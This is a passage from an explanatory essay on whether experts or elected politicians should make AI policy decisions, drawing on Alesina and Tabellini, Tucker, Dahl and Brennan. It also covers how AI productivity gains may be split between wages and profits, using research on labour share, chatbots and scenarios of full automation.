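Luck can remove the official's advantage. Suppose the result also includes random noise with standard deviation *s*. Observers then give the official credit for only part of a good result, and her effort falls to *σ*²/(*σ*² + *s*²). The politician's falls to 1/√(2π(*σ*² + *s*²)). With *σ* = 1 and *s* = 1, the official's effort is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. With *s* = 3, the politician makes slightly more effort, 0.13 against 0.10. This is a problem for leaving AI safety to experts, because a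 careless regulator may go for years without an accident while a careful one may have an accident in the first month.

The model also assumes that the official's audience wants what the public wants. A central banker's reputation depends largely on inflation, which everyone can see. An AI evaluator's next job may well be at one of the companies she evaluates, and being known as reasonable with developers could help her career more than being known for catching their mistakes.

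### Splitting the cake

The second part of the same paper covers policies that divide money among three voters. Whoever is in charge decides what each voter gets. For the customer-service model, the voters could be three equally large groups with a gain of $1.2 billion to share.

The politician needs a majority, so she gives $600 million to each of two groups and nothing to the third. An official with instructions to be fair gives each group $400 million. An official without such instructions divides the money arbitrarily, at worst giving all $1.2 billion to one group, because her reputation depends on the size of the total and not on who receives it.

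A voter who does not yet know which group she will belong to can expect her group to receive $400 million on average in all three cases. If she cares only about averages, she should choose whoever will work harder. If she is cautious, the division matters too. Suppose she values a sum by its square root, so that losing a large share hurts her more than gaining one pleases her. Measured in millions, the fair official is worth √400, or 20, to her. The politician gives her a two-thirds chance of $600 million, which is worth about 16.3. The official who gives everything to one group at random gives her a one-third chance of $1,200 million, which is worth about 11.5. She would therefore prefer the fair official, then the politician, then the arbitrary official.

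So the model allows experts to handle redistribution if someone can say in advance what "fair" means and trust the official to carry it out. That is easy with three identical voters, but the people with a claim on the $1.2 billion are not identical. Fairness could mean equal sums, sums in proportion to lost pay, or help for the poorest first. A legislature could write any of these into law and an official could apply it faithfully, but the legislature would have made most of the redistributive decision by choosing among them.

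Politicians have their own reason to keep control of how money is divided. Once voters have seen the incumbent share it out, the two favoured groups know what they will get from her but can't tell whether a rival would leave them out, so they will put up with a less able incumbent. If average ability is 2 and *σ* = 1, the politician's effort falls from 0.40 to 0.30 when she also controls the division, but her chance of re-election rises from 50% to 78%. Alesina and Tabellini use this to explain why governments hardly ever delegate redistribution, even when voters would prefer them to.

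Alesina and Tabellini's view of officials had softened by 2007. In their 2004 working paper, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, they judged the arbitrary official the more plausible case, because the world is too complex for precise instructions about redistribution. In the 2007 version, they say only that such instructions may be difficult, and cite India's Finance Commission, which shares revenue among the states, as an example of it being done. The equations are the same in both versions, but the economists changed their opinion of how often real life resembles the good case, and one commission is thin support for that change.

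### Changing goals, losers and lobbies

Most policies involve several tasks, which strengthens the case for giving the decision to politicians. An official needs a mission set in advance. If there is a 60% chance that the public will want one thing and a 40% chance that it will want another, the sensible mission names the first, and the official has a 40% chance of working on the wrong task. A politician can change direction when the voters do. Part II of *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) therefore favors politicians where social preferences are uncertain. Views about AI are very unsettled, which counts against giving any agency a broad and permanent mission to manage it.

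Politicians also have an advantage when a policy is good overall but leaves some people worse off. The working paper gives the example of a badly needed highway that would harm the owners of nearby property. An official may build a better road, but a politician can combine the road with compensation for the owners. Similarly, an agency with orders to maximise output would admit the customer-service model for its $1.2 billion, but it could not tax the employers to support the workers who lost their jobs. A legislature could do both in one law, though it might not.

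Lobbying, by contrast, can be a reason to give the decision to an official. In the working paper, interest groups can influence officials only through bribes, which are illegal, but can influence politicians through campaign contributions, which are legal. Alesina and Tabellini think the public is safer with the official where courts are strong and a small industry has a lot at stake. Few industries have more at stake than frontier AI companies. But Alesina and Tabellini concede in a footnote that companies can also reward officials with well-paid jobs later, which is legal in many countries.

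### Promises that politicians cannot keep

The usual economic argument for independent central banks has little to do with talent. It concerns time inconsistency, which arises when a government has good reason to promise something and, later, good reason to break the promise. The working paper includes a compact version. Voters want jobs (*y*₁) and low inflation (*y*₂), and the person in charge can make an effort on each:

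*y*₁ = *θ* + *a*₁ − (*a*₂ − *a*₂ᵉ)

*y*₂ = *θ* + *a*₂

Fighting inflation reduces employment only to the extent that people did not expect it. Once they have formed their expectations, however, any gain on inflation is offset by an equal loss on jobs, so the combined total doesn't change. A politician whom voters judge on that total gains nothing by fighting inflation, so she doesn't, and people learn to expect that. An official responsible only for inflation will fight it. People expect that too, so inflation falls without any loss of jobs.

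A government can announce that it will withdraw any AI model that fails a safety test after release. But by the time a customer-service model fails, thousands of employers may depend on it, and ministers will be tempted to leave it in use. The company that makes the model can foresee this and spend less on safeguards. An agency that cared mainly about its reputation for enforcing the rule would make the threat of withdrawal more believable.

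#### Blinder's case for delegating more

Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, used to defend its independence by arguing that monetary policy is technical, that its effects take years to appear, and that its pain comes before its benefits. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he recalled being troubled by the "nasty little thought" that the same argument applied just as well to taxes, health and the environment, which elected politicians controlled. He first wondered whether this undermined the case for independent central banks, and then whether other policies should be made more like monetary policy.

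His example was an independent tax authority, which he described "without necessarily advocating". Congress would decide what to tax, which activities to encourage and how far to redistribute. The authority would either settle the details within those limits or design a whole tax code for Congress to accept or reject in a single vote. Congress had already used such a vote to close military bases when it could not agree on its own list.

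Blinder saw "a genuine dilemma" in policies that benefit or harm particular groups. Interest groups do the most damage there, which is a reason to bring in experts, but those decisions also most need a judgement about who should win. He also admitted that evidence is seldom conclusive and that technocrats have political views, which affect their judgements. His proposal is less radical than it sounds, because elected politicians would still choose the distributional goals, and would have to state them more openly than they do in a tax code full of exemptions.

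#### Tucker's criteria

Paul Tucker spent three decades at the Bank of England and came away worried about how much power people like him had acquired. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, argues that expertise cannot justify independence, because a body of experts could publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. He would delegate only if three main conditions hold:

- the public has broadly settled what it wants the policy to achieve
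- politicians have a problem committing themselves to it credibly
- the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full list of seven criteria. The others include that the tools should be expected to work, that experts outside the agency should be able to judge it, and that the agency should not materially shift political power. Tucker also has detailed rules for designing an agency, which apply only after a decision to delegate has passed these tests.

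In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker replied to Blinder that commitment problems occur throughout government, so if they were enough to justify delegation, agencies could end up deciding nearly everything. He thinks citizens know instinctively where delegation should stop, because they do not want unelected officials making big choices about distribution or basic values.

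Tucker's argument is weakest where it treats the rarity of independent tax authorities as evidence that the public objects to them. It might be, but politicians in Alesina and Tabellini's model would refuse to create such authorities whatever the public thought. Tucker's better argument is that people can vote out a government when policy fails and still support the system of government, but they cannot vote out an agency, so its failures may eventually turn them against the system.

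His criteria are hard to satisfy. According to a review of his book in The American Interest, governments almost never specify an agency's goal as clearly as he asks. One bad case is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which the United States created in 2008. It has to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect financial stability all at once. Congress left the political choice among these goals to the agency's single director, and that choice determines who can buy a house.

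AI safety passes some of these tests more easily than others. Most people want to avoid catastrophe, and the threat to withdraw a failing model creates a commitment problem. But the experts' performance is hard to monitor. Anyone can check inflation every month, whereas a legislature could learn very little about an AI safety agency from a decade without a serious failure. Suppose the law tells the agency to admit only models with at most a 2% yearly chance of serious failure, and the agency carelessly admits one with a 5% chance. That model still has a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure, compared with 82% for a model at the legal limit.

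Bank regulation has the same weakness. Money and Banking finds the Federal Reserve's work on financial resilience much harder to monitor than its work on inflation, partly because no law specifies how rare crises should be and partly because the information belongs to the banks. Tucker suggests the legislature could set a tolerable frequency of crises. An AI law could do that too, but outsiders would still have to judge the agency by its methods and evidence long before they could judge it by results.

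### What independence achieved, and for whom

Central banks are the best available test of delegation, since many countries have delegated decisions to them for decades. In 1993 Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Alesina and Summers found no connection between independence and either economic growth or unemployment, although in his essay Blinder also credits independent central banks with steadier growth and employment.

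The countries with independent central banks had lower inflation with no visible loss of output, but this doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence and low inflation both came from a powerful financial sector, which dislikes inflation and supports central banks that fight it. Germans' memories of hyperinflation could also have led to both a strict central bank and low inflation. The comparison is good evidence that a country can delegate monetary policy without seriously damaging its economy, and weaker evidence that delegation alone would lower inflation elsewhere.

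Low inflation protects people who have lent money and makes life harder for those who owe it, which is why Phenomenal World (2021) describes central banks as political institutions. Olivier Coibion and colleagues found that unexpected interest rate rises in the United States increased inequality in earnings, income and spending. Cutting rates and buying bonds, as central banks did after the 2008 financial crisis, raises the price of assets that rich people mostly own, but it also saves jobs. Bank of England economists estimated in 2018 that the percentage gains from this policy in Britain had been broadly similar for rich and poor households, though the rich gained far more in pounds because they had more to begin with.

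#### Dietsch's objection

If central banks affect distribution this much, Tucker's criteria seem to forbid the institution he took as his model. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* (2019), the philosopher Peter Dietsch argues that if independent agencies may not make distributional trade-offs, governments would have to end the independence of central banks. He does not want that, because independence makes monetary policy more credible, but he thinks leaving their distributive effects unchecked would be just as bad. He proposes looking for institutions that could manage this tension.

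Tucker can answer that he ruled out only "big choices", and that a side effect of fighting inflation is not a choice to favour creditors. That answer works if the bank has only one sensible way to reach its target. If it could either raise rates or restrict lending, and the two would hurt different people, choosing between them partly means choosing whom to hurt. Central banks have tended to avoid this question. Dietsch, Fontan and Claveau (2016), in *Central Banking and Inequality*, complain that the banks describe their effects on inequality as unintended and outside their mandate.

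Making inequality part of the mandate would also draw unelected officials into partisan disputes and threaten their independence, according to *Should reducing inequality be a central bank mandate* (2023), from OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks. The paper recommends that these officials consider inequality but leave the duty to reduce it to legislators. Tucker's criterion seems most workable if read the same way: an agency may affect distribution if elected politicians set its goal, it publishes the effects, and someone with the power to tax and spend can offset them.

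The last condition is the most likely to fail. A legislature can compensate borrowers for high interest rates, but often doesn't, and the side effects of the agency's decision then become the country's policy by default. An agency could approve the customer-service model and publish an excellent forecast of the job losses, but the workers would be no better off if the legislature ignored the forecast.

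The original reason for delegating can also disappear. Summers told Tucker in 2017 that central banks needed independence when governments were tempted to cause too much inflation, but that this argument had lost force when there was too little. Tucker replied that politicians would have found it hard to support the economy after 2008, because low interest rates anger voters with savings. Whoever is right, a delegation that made sense in one decade has to be justified again in the next, and AI changes much faster than monetary policy.

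### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Under these economic tests, a decision goes to whoever would produce better results. Some democratic theorists object that good results are not enough. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl took the hardest case he could find, nuclear strategy. Its decisions are technical and secret, and a mistake could kill most of the people affected. Citizens had in practice left these decisions to a small group of specialists.

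Dahl called rule by the specially qualified "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato. Guardians would need technical knowledge, but they would also need to know which ends are worth pursuing and to care more about the public's good than their own. Training as a physicist or strategist provides only the technical knowledge. Whether to threaten millions of civilians with nuclear weapons to deter an attack is a moral question, and strategists have no special standing to answer it. Even their technical knowledge was doubtful, since nobody had fought a war between two nuclear-armed powers using those weapons.

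Dahl accepted that people can hand a decision to an expert, as patients do with surgeons, so long as they keep final control. He objected that the public had never really had that control over nuclear weapons and had no obvious way to get it. Frontier AI is similar to nuclear weapons in its technical difficulty and the lack of experience with it, but less so in secrecy and speed. A country can take months to decide about a customer-service model, while a president may have only minutes to respond to a missile.

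The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to command: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepted that some people know more about politics than others, but held that power over other people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept. Any list of the wise would meet reasonable objections, since the people on it might share a bias that nobody has yet noticed, for instance because most of them come from the same class or profession.

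That worry applies fairly well to AI evaluators. Many have worked for the companies they assess or hope to, and many live in the same few cities. Even if they all act in good faith, a group of call-centre workers might notice different things. However, Estlund thought that democracy also needs to make reasonably good decisions, or else people might as well toss a coin, so his argument doesn't favour every popular procedure.

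Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, built his reply on that concession. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he agreed that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but argued that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent rule. If a jury convicted a defendant without listening to the evidence, we would think it had wronged him, even though nobody else had a right to be on the jury. Brennan argued that voters who choose a government in ignorance wrong their fellow citizens in the same way.

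Brennan's argument is a serious one against letting a badly informed vote settle whether a model is safe. It has less force on how to divide $1.2 billion, where it is unclear what competence would mean. The principle also applies to experts. If evaluators have no reliable way to estimate a risk, their decision is incompetent too, and the argument gives no reason to prefer it.

One of his proposals is meant to separate knowledge from interests. Everyone would vote, state their demographic group and take a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. A poor worker who knew little about politics would be counted as a better-informed poor worker. But somebody would have to write the test and choose the statistical model. In a country arguing about AI, both sides would fight over whether a question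 about expected job losses had a correct answer.

### The tests applied to AI decisions

Together, these writers suggest several questions to ask before handing a decision to experts. Can someone state the goal in advance, and can outsiders tell whether the agency met it? Would politicians have trouble sticking to that goal? Does the decision choose winners and losers, and if so, can another body compensate the losers? The table applies these questions to eight decisions. "Experts" means that a specialist body could make the final decision within limits set by law, and "politicians" means that experts should only advise.

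| Decision | Who should decide | Main reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to test a model for cyberattack skills | Experts | Ability varies widely and other specialists can check the work | Choices about borderline results favour some people over others |
| Whether a model has crossed a threshold already in law | Experts | The goal is fixed, and politicians may be tempted to spare a popular product | A vague threshold gives the choice back to the experts |
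| How much risk of serious failure to accept | Politicians | It weighs one group's safety against another's income | Few voters find small probabilities easy to compare |
| Whether to suspend a released model after a dangerous failure | Experts, for a limited period | Speed matters and the commitment problem is severe | A long suspension could close businesses that rely on the model |
| How fast frontier AI may advance | Politicians set the limit, experts measure it | Preferences are unsettled and the stakes include lives on both sides | Politicians may relax the limit whenever a rival country gains ground |
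| Whether to admit the customer-service model | Politicians at first | The answer depends on whose gains count and on help for the losers | An agency could decide later cases under clear rules |
| Which displaced workers qualify for a payment | Politicians write the rule, officials apply it | "Fair" has several meanings, but a chosen rule is easy to check | Hard cases may need judgement that the rule does not provide |
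| The rate of a tax on AI profits | Politicians | It is a direct choice about who pays | Experts may be better at defining an AI profit |

Responsibility for the decision is most likely to shift in the case of the customer-service model. Suppose parliament passes a law that counts only gains to residents and treats a dollar lost in a disaster as 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary loss. The $0.6 billion gained by residents is then set against a weighted loss of $30 billion, so the break-even probability of disaster is 2% a year. An agency could apply that rule to later models without choosing the weights itself. For this model, though, 2% is also the evaluators' best estimate, so the decision would depend on how they had counted the doubtful simulated years. Unless the law also specified how to count those years, parliament would be delegating more than it intended.

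It is doubtful that experts should set the limit on frontier progress, for a different reason. The public has not settled what the limit is for, and the available measures of capability are poor, so an independent agency would have no clear goal and no reliable way to measure progress towards it. The limit does have the strongest commitment problem in the table, because every government will want to loosen it once its own companies fall behind, and a similar problem is the argument for making central banks independent. A legislature could instead set a first limit for a fixed term and require a public vote of its members to relax it early, so that politicians could break the promise only openly.

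## How gains in productivity are divided between wages and profits

Whichever body admits the customer-service model, somebody will receive the extra $1.2 billion a year. How much of it goes to the workers depends on the labour share, because

average pay = labour share × output per worker

Before the model arrives, each worker produces $60,000 and gets 60% of it, or $36,000. Afterwards each worker produces $72,000, and their pay depends on what share of that they get.

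| Labour share | Average pay | Workers' part of the $1.2 billion | Everyone else's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $43,200 | $720 million | $480 million |
| 55% | $39,600 | $360 million | $840 million |
| 50% | $36,000 | Nothing | $1.2 billion |

The customer-service model is equally safe in every row. At a share of 50%, each worker produces a fifth more than before but earns the same. If the share fell further, pay would go down.

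The table assumes that the industry sells 20% more. If customers want no more calls answered than before, about 83,300 people can do the work of 100,000, and 16,700 jobs are lost. Employers might then divide the old wage bill of $3.6 billion among the remaining workers, who would earn $43,200 each. The labour share would still be 60%, even though one worker in six would have lost their job. So a stable labour share means that workers as a group get the same fraction as before, but it doesn't show how individual workers fare.

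### What moves the labour share

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain why the share rises or falls. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist now at Yale, offered an explanation in papers from 2018 onwards. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. In the simplest version, every task takes a fixed part of total spending, and the labour share is the part spent on tasks people do. If customer service consists of ten equally costly tasks and people do six of them, the labour share is 60%.

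Suppose the customer-service model takes over one of the six tasks, such as looking up a caller's account. The labour share falls to 50%, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Automation also makes the service cheaper to produce, so output per worker rises, which is the productivity effect. If output rises by 20%, the two effects cancel and pay stays at $36,000. If it rises by 10%, pay falls to $33,000, and if it rises by 40%, pay rises to $42,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace people without raising productivity much, such as automated phone menus.

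Technology can also create new tasks for people, such as checking the model's answers or dealing with callers it has confused. If these tasks bring the labour share back up to 55%, pay rises to $39,600.

In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these effects in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, and new tasks increased it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, the reduction from displacement rose to 0.7% a year and the increase from new tasks fell to 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, because nobody had recorded the tasks. If companies had gained more power to raise prices, some of the resulting fall in labour's share would have looked like displacement.

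The simple task model assumes competitive markets, but real pay also depends on bargaining. Suppose a customer-service worker could earn $20,000 elsewhere, and that she gets 40% of whatever she produces beyond that. When she produces $60,000, she earns 20,000 + 0.4 × 40,000, or $36,000. If AI raises her output to $72,000, she earns $40,800. But other employers can buy the same AI and may no longer want to hire her. If her best alternative falls to $12,000, she earns 12,000 + 0.4 × 60,000, which is $36,000 again, because she is more productive but also easier to replace. A strong union could raise her share above 40%.

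Market power affects how much employers and workers have to bargain over. If only one company sells a good customer-service model, it can charge employers nearly $12,000 a year for each worker who uses it, leaving almost nothing for employers or workers. Competition among sellers would bring the price down towards the cost of running the model. Employers competing with each other would then pass some of the gain to callers.

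Workers can recover part of what they lose in wages if they own shares in the companies that profit, but most own too few to recover much. In the United States, 42% of people owned no stocks in 2022, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). The paper puts the Gini coefficient for stock ownership at well over 0.9, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) argues that new technology increases inequality partly because it raises the incomes of people who own capital.

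### How much of a gain reaches workers' pay

Economists call the fraction of a gain that reaches workers the pass-through. It is hard to measure because companies that do well may also hire better people or be in a booming industry. To address this, *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) compares American companies whose first patent application was initially allowed with those whose first application was initially rejected, among applications from the same year and technical field. The two groups had been on similar paths before the decision, so the later differences between them probably came from the patent.

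Kline and colleagues found that approval of a patent in the most valuable fifth of patents raised a company's surplus, roughly its pay and profits together, by $12,400 per worker each year. Pay rose by about $3,700 per worker, or 30 cents for every dollar of added surplus. People who had been at the company since the year it applied for the patent got 61 cents. They detected no increase in the pay of new hires.

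At the same rates, the extra $12,000 per customer-service worker would bring average pay to $39,600, with established staff earning about $43,300 and newcomers $36,000. These figures almost exactly match the table's three rows, so people in the same office could fall in different rows.

Kline and colleagues think that companies share the gain with experienced staff to keep them, because replacing one costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year. The raises went mostly to men and to people in the better-paid half of the company. Customer-service workers are probably easier to replace than the staff of a small innovative firm, and an AI system that shows beginners what to say makes them easier still to replace. A patent also gives one company an advantage over its rivals, while any employer can buy the customer-service model. For both reasons, 30 cents may be too high an estimate of the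 customer-service workers' share.

#### Chatbots in Denmark

The best direct evidence on AI comes from Denmark, where researchers can match survey answers to official pay records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including customer support. It compared the pay of chatbot users with that of similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By December 2024, chatbots had changed average earnings by no more than 2% either way. The result was the same for people who used them every day and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users, but that gap already existed before ChatGPT appeared.

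In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, and only an estimated 3–7% of that gain reached their pay. The comparable figure in the patent study is about 35%. At the Danish rate, a 20% rise in productivity would raise a customer-service worker's pay by 0.6% to 1.4%, or about $200 to $500 a year. The Danish estimate is uncertain because it divides an effect close to zero by a small saving that workers reported themselves. But the 2025 data could rule out a pay rise of more than 1%, so workers clearly did not receive the whole gain.

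Part of the explanation may be that employers had little to share. In the 2026 version, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some may have been content with easier work at the same pay. An employer may not notice a worker who saves a minute or two an hour, but would notice a 20% rise in output. The Danish records also end in 2024, when chatbots mostly helped people with their work, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that can do most of a job.

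The study did find gains for one group, chatbot users who changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and they tended to move into better-paid jobs where chatbots were more useful. Humlum and Vestergaard see this as a possible route to higher pay for more people, but people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so chatbots can't have caused all of the extra growth.

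#### Early industrial Britain

Wages can lag behind productivity for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%, so wages eventually closed much of the gap. But sixty years is longer than most people's working lives, and a hand-loom weaver who lost his trade in 1820 did not benefit from the higher wages of 1880.

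In Allen's explanation, profits rose because the new machines needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce. Factory owners invested those profits, and once there was enough capital for the growing workforce, wages began to keep up. *Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson, gives more credit to trade unions, the spread of the vote and new technologies that needed more workers. If Allen's account also holds for AI, high profits may be a necessary stage on the way to higher wages, and taking too much of them too early could prolong that stage. On Acemoglu and Johnson's account, waiting achieves little unless workers also gain power. Historians also disagree about when wages began to grow, since Gregory Clark's price data show growth earlier than Allen's do.

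### The labour market in 2026

American workers now receive a smaller share of output than at any time since official figures began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share of businesses outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.1%, while hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation. These figures are preliminary, but they fit a pattern in which pay rises about half as fast as productivity.

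It is much less clear whether AI is responsible. The American labour share has been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the recent gains seem to come less from technology than from companies shedding workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021. The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, wrote in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large".

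Figures for particular jobs are more suggestive. According to Lee Yoon-gu's Korean article *New Hires and Call Centres Are at Risk* (2026), Goldman Sachs reported in August that job growth since late 2022 had slowed in the industries most exposed to AI, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. This comparison cannot show that AI caused the slowdown, because those industries may have had other problems. The Danish study also found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but employers that had adopted chatbots had cut no more young workers than employers that hadn't.

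Call centres come closest to the hypothetical case. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. In the middle-income countries the company studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

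Yet outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines, where the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may be helping: Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI helps people work across languages. An early translation tool on eBay similarly raised international exports of goods by 17.5%.

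This adds a possibility missing from the labour-share table. Employers in the hypothetical country could use the AI to move calls to cheaper workers abroad. People would still answer the phones, and they might be better paid than before, but the 100,000 workers at home would lose their jobs.

### If machines can do nearly every task

AI in 2026 is far from doing all human work. Several economists have asked what would happen to wages if it did, and their answers range from collapse to modest growth.

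Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and investment, much like the one in Allen's account of Britain. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, such as by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. The economy needs some of every task, so while only people can do the most complex ones, adding machines makes human work scarcer and raises wages. But automation also pushes people into the shrinking set of tasks that remain, where they compete with one another.

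If there are always harder tasks left, the effect on wages depends on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year eventually raises wages by 2% a year. Faster automation makes wages grow faster, up to a rate of 9% of remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse.

Wages also collapse if human abilities have a limit that machines can reach. If machines reach it in 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse shortly before the 20 years are up. If they reach it in five, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks and then slows down. Wages collapse there too but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up. The collapse takes wages from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the simulation's units,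 a fall of 64%, while the fully automated economy grows by 18% a year.

In Korinek and Suh's model, new jobs give workers no lasting protection. The model divides work into very small pieces and treats a new job, such as writing prompts for AI, as a new combination of old pieces, so once machines can do every piece, they can also do every new job.

#### Restrepo's more hopeful result

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI learns to do everything, but he finds that total wages end up at least as high as before. In his account, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. If it cost $20,000 a year to run an AI system that did a customer-service worker's job, no employer would pay a person more than that to do it. He suggests that customer support may be one of the jobs that are never fully automated, because the economy can grow without it. Pay in such jobs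 would still be below the cost of replacing the workers with machines. Because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

His argument that wages nevertheless hold up is ingenious. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they earned before. In a competitive economy people already work where they produce most, so workers who stay outside the zone must be earning at least that much.

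The two papers seem to contradict each other mainly because they start from different assumptions. Before AGI, Restrepo's workers produce everything with their skills alone, while Korinek and Suh's workers already use machines. Without those machines, each of Korinek and Suh's workers would produce 0.5 units, the same as the collapsed wage. Restrepo's guarantee therefore covers only what workers could make without anyone else's equipment. Restrepo accepts that the guarantee fails if production also needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Korinek and Suh similarly find that a fixed supply of minerals is worse for wages. Few of today's workers could earn their present pay without land, buildings or electricity that belong to someone else, so Korinek and Suh's gloomier result seems closer to their situation.

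Restrepo's guarantee also applies to workers as a group, not to each worker. If automation depends on better algorithms, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when AI learns the occupation's last remaining task. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, the change is gradual and workers have time to move to other occupations.

#### A labour share of zero

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, are more concerned with who would own the machines. Capital has usually received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. They argue that it has stayed in that range because machines lose value when there aren't enough people to use them. Once robots can run without people, this no longer holds, and capital's share approaches 100%. If everyone's wealth then earned the same return, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75,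 which is the current coefficient for wealth. It would probably rise further, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to automated production.

Trammell and Patel also say that the labour share might instead rise if even a few important services still need people, because demand for those people could soar. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticised their essay for conflating separate issues, including how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. The rate of wear matters because a machine that wears out in two years earns its owner much less than its sales suggest.

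Workers can be well paid even if the labour share is tiny. By the equation at the start, a labour share of 1% would support today's American pay if output per worker were 53 times higher. Workers would be no poorer, but they would depend on an economy that hardly needed their work, and almost all the income would go to other people.

### Whether engineers can choose the split

The people who design AI products may have quite a large say in who gains from higher productivity. A developer can build a customer-service model to take calls by itself, or to listen to a call and suggest answers to the person handling it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the second kind of tool among more than 5,000 customer-support workers at an American software company. Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners improved the most, and the most experienced workers hardly improved.

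Acemoglu has built a political programme on this choice. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), he, Johnson and the economist David Autor argued that AI could give people new and more expert tasks. For example, a nurse could make some decisions that now need a doctor, and an electrician could diagnose faults in unfamiliar equipment. In the task model, such tools would create work for people instead of displacing them. The three economists think companies invest too little in them. Many tax systems favour machines over workers, and AI laboratories judge progress by how well a system matches a human. An employer that automates a job also doesn't suffer the harm to the worker, her family or her town.

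The Danish survey gives this case modest support. About 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, and about 17% did where employers had actively promoted chatbots. Employers' choices therefore seem to affect whether new work appears, though the new work had not raised pay by 2024.

Critics doubt that a designer can tell which tools are good for workers. Gans and his colleagues Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb give the example of London's taxi drivers, who spent years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill and took away much of their advantage, but it also let many thousands of other people earn money by driving. Whether it replaced workers or helped them depends on which workers one considers. The software company's tool raises the same difficulty, because it helps a beginner do an expert's job and so gives the company less reason to pay for experts.

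The employer also makes a choice that the tool's designer doesn't control. If a tool makes 100,000 workers 20% more productive, their employer can keep them all and raise their pay, or use the same code to produce the original output with about 83,300 workers at the old pay.

Others doubt that anyone can steer technology. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, argued in 2025 that inventions arrive when earlier discoveries make them possible, and that people working separately often make the same one at about the same time. In their view, if one company or country refuses to build AI that replaces workers, another will build it and undercut the first. This is a good argument that such AI will eventually exist, but a weaker one about when. Timing matters a great deal to wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations, which suggest that slowing automation on the way to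 AGI could bring workers significant gains, although society would give up a growing part of its output.

Supporters of steering can point to solar power, which became cheap partly because governments subsidised it for decades when it was expensive. Officials could easily measure how much electricity a panel produced and how much carbon it saved. There is no comparable measure for pro-worker AI. An official deciding whether to subsidise the customer-service model would have to predict how employers would use it and decide whether a raise for beginners was worth a pay cut for veterans.

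## Ways to share the gains, and what each leaves to be decided

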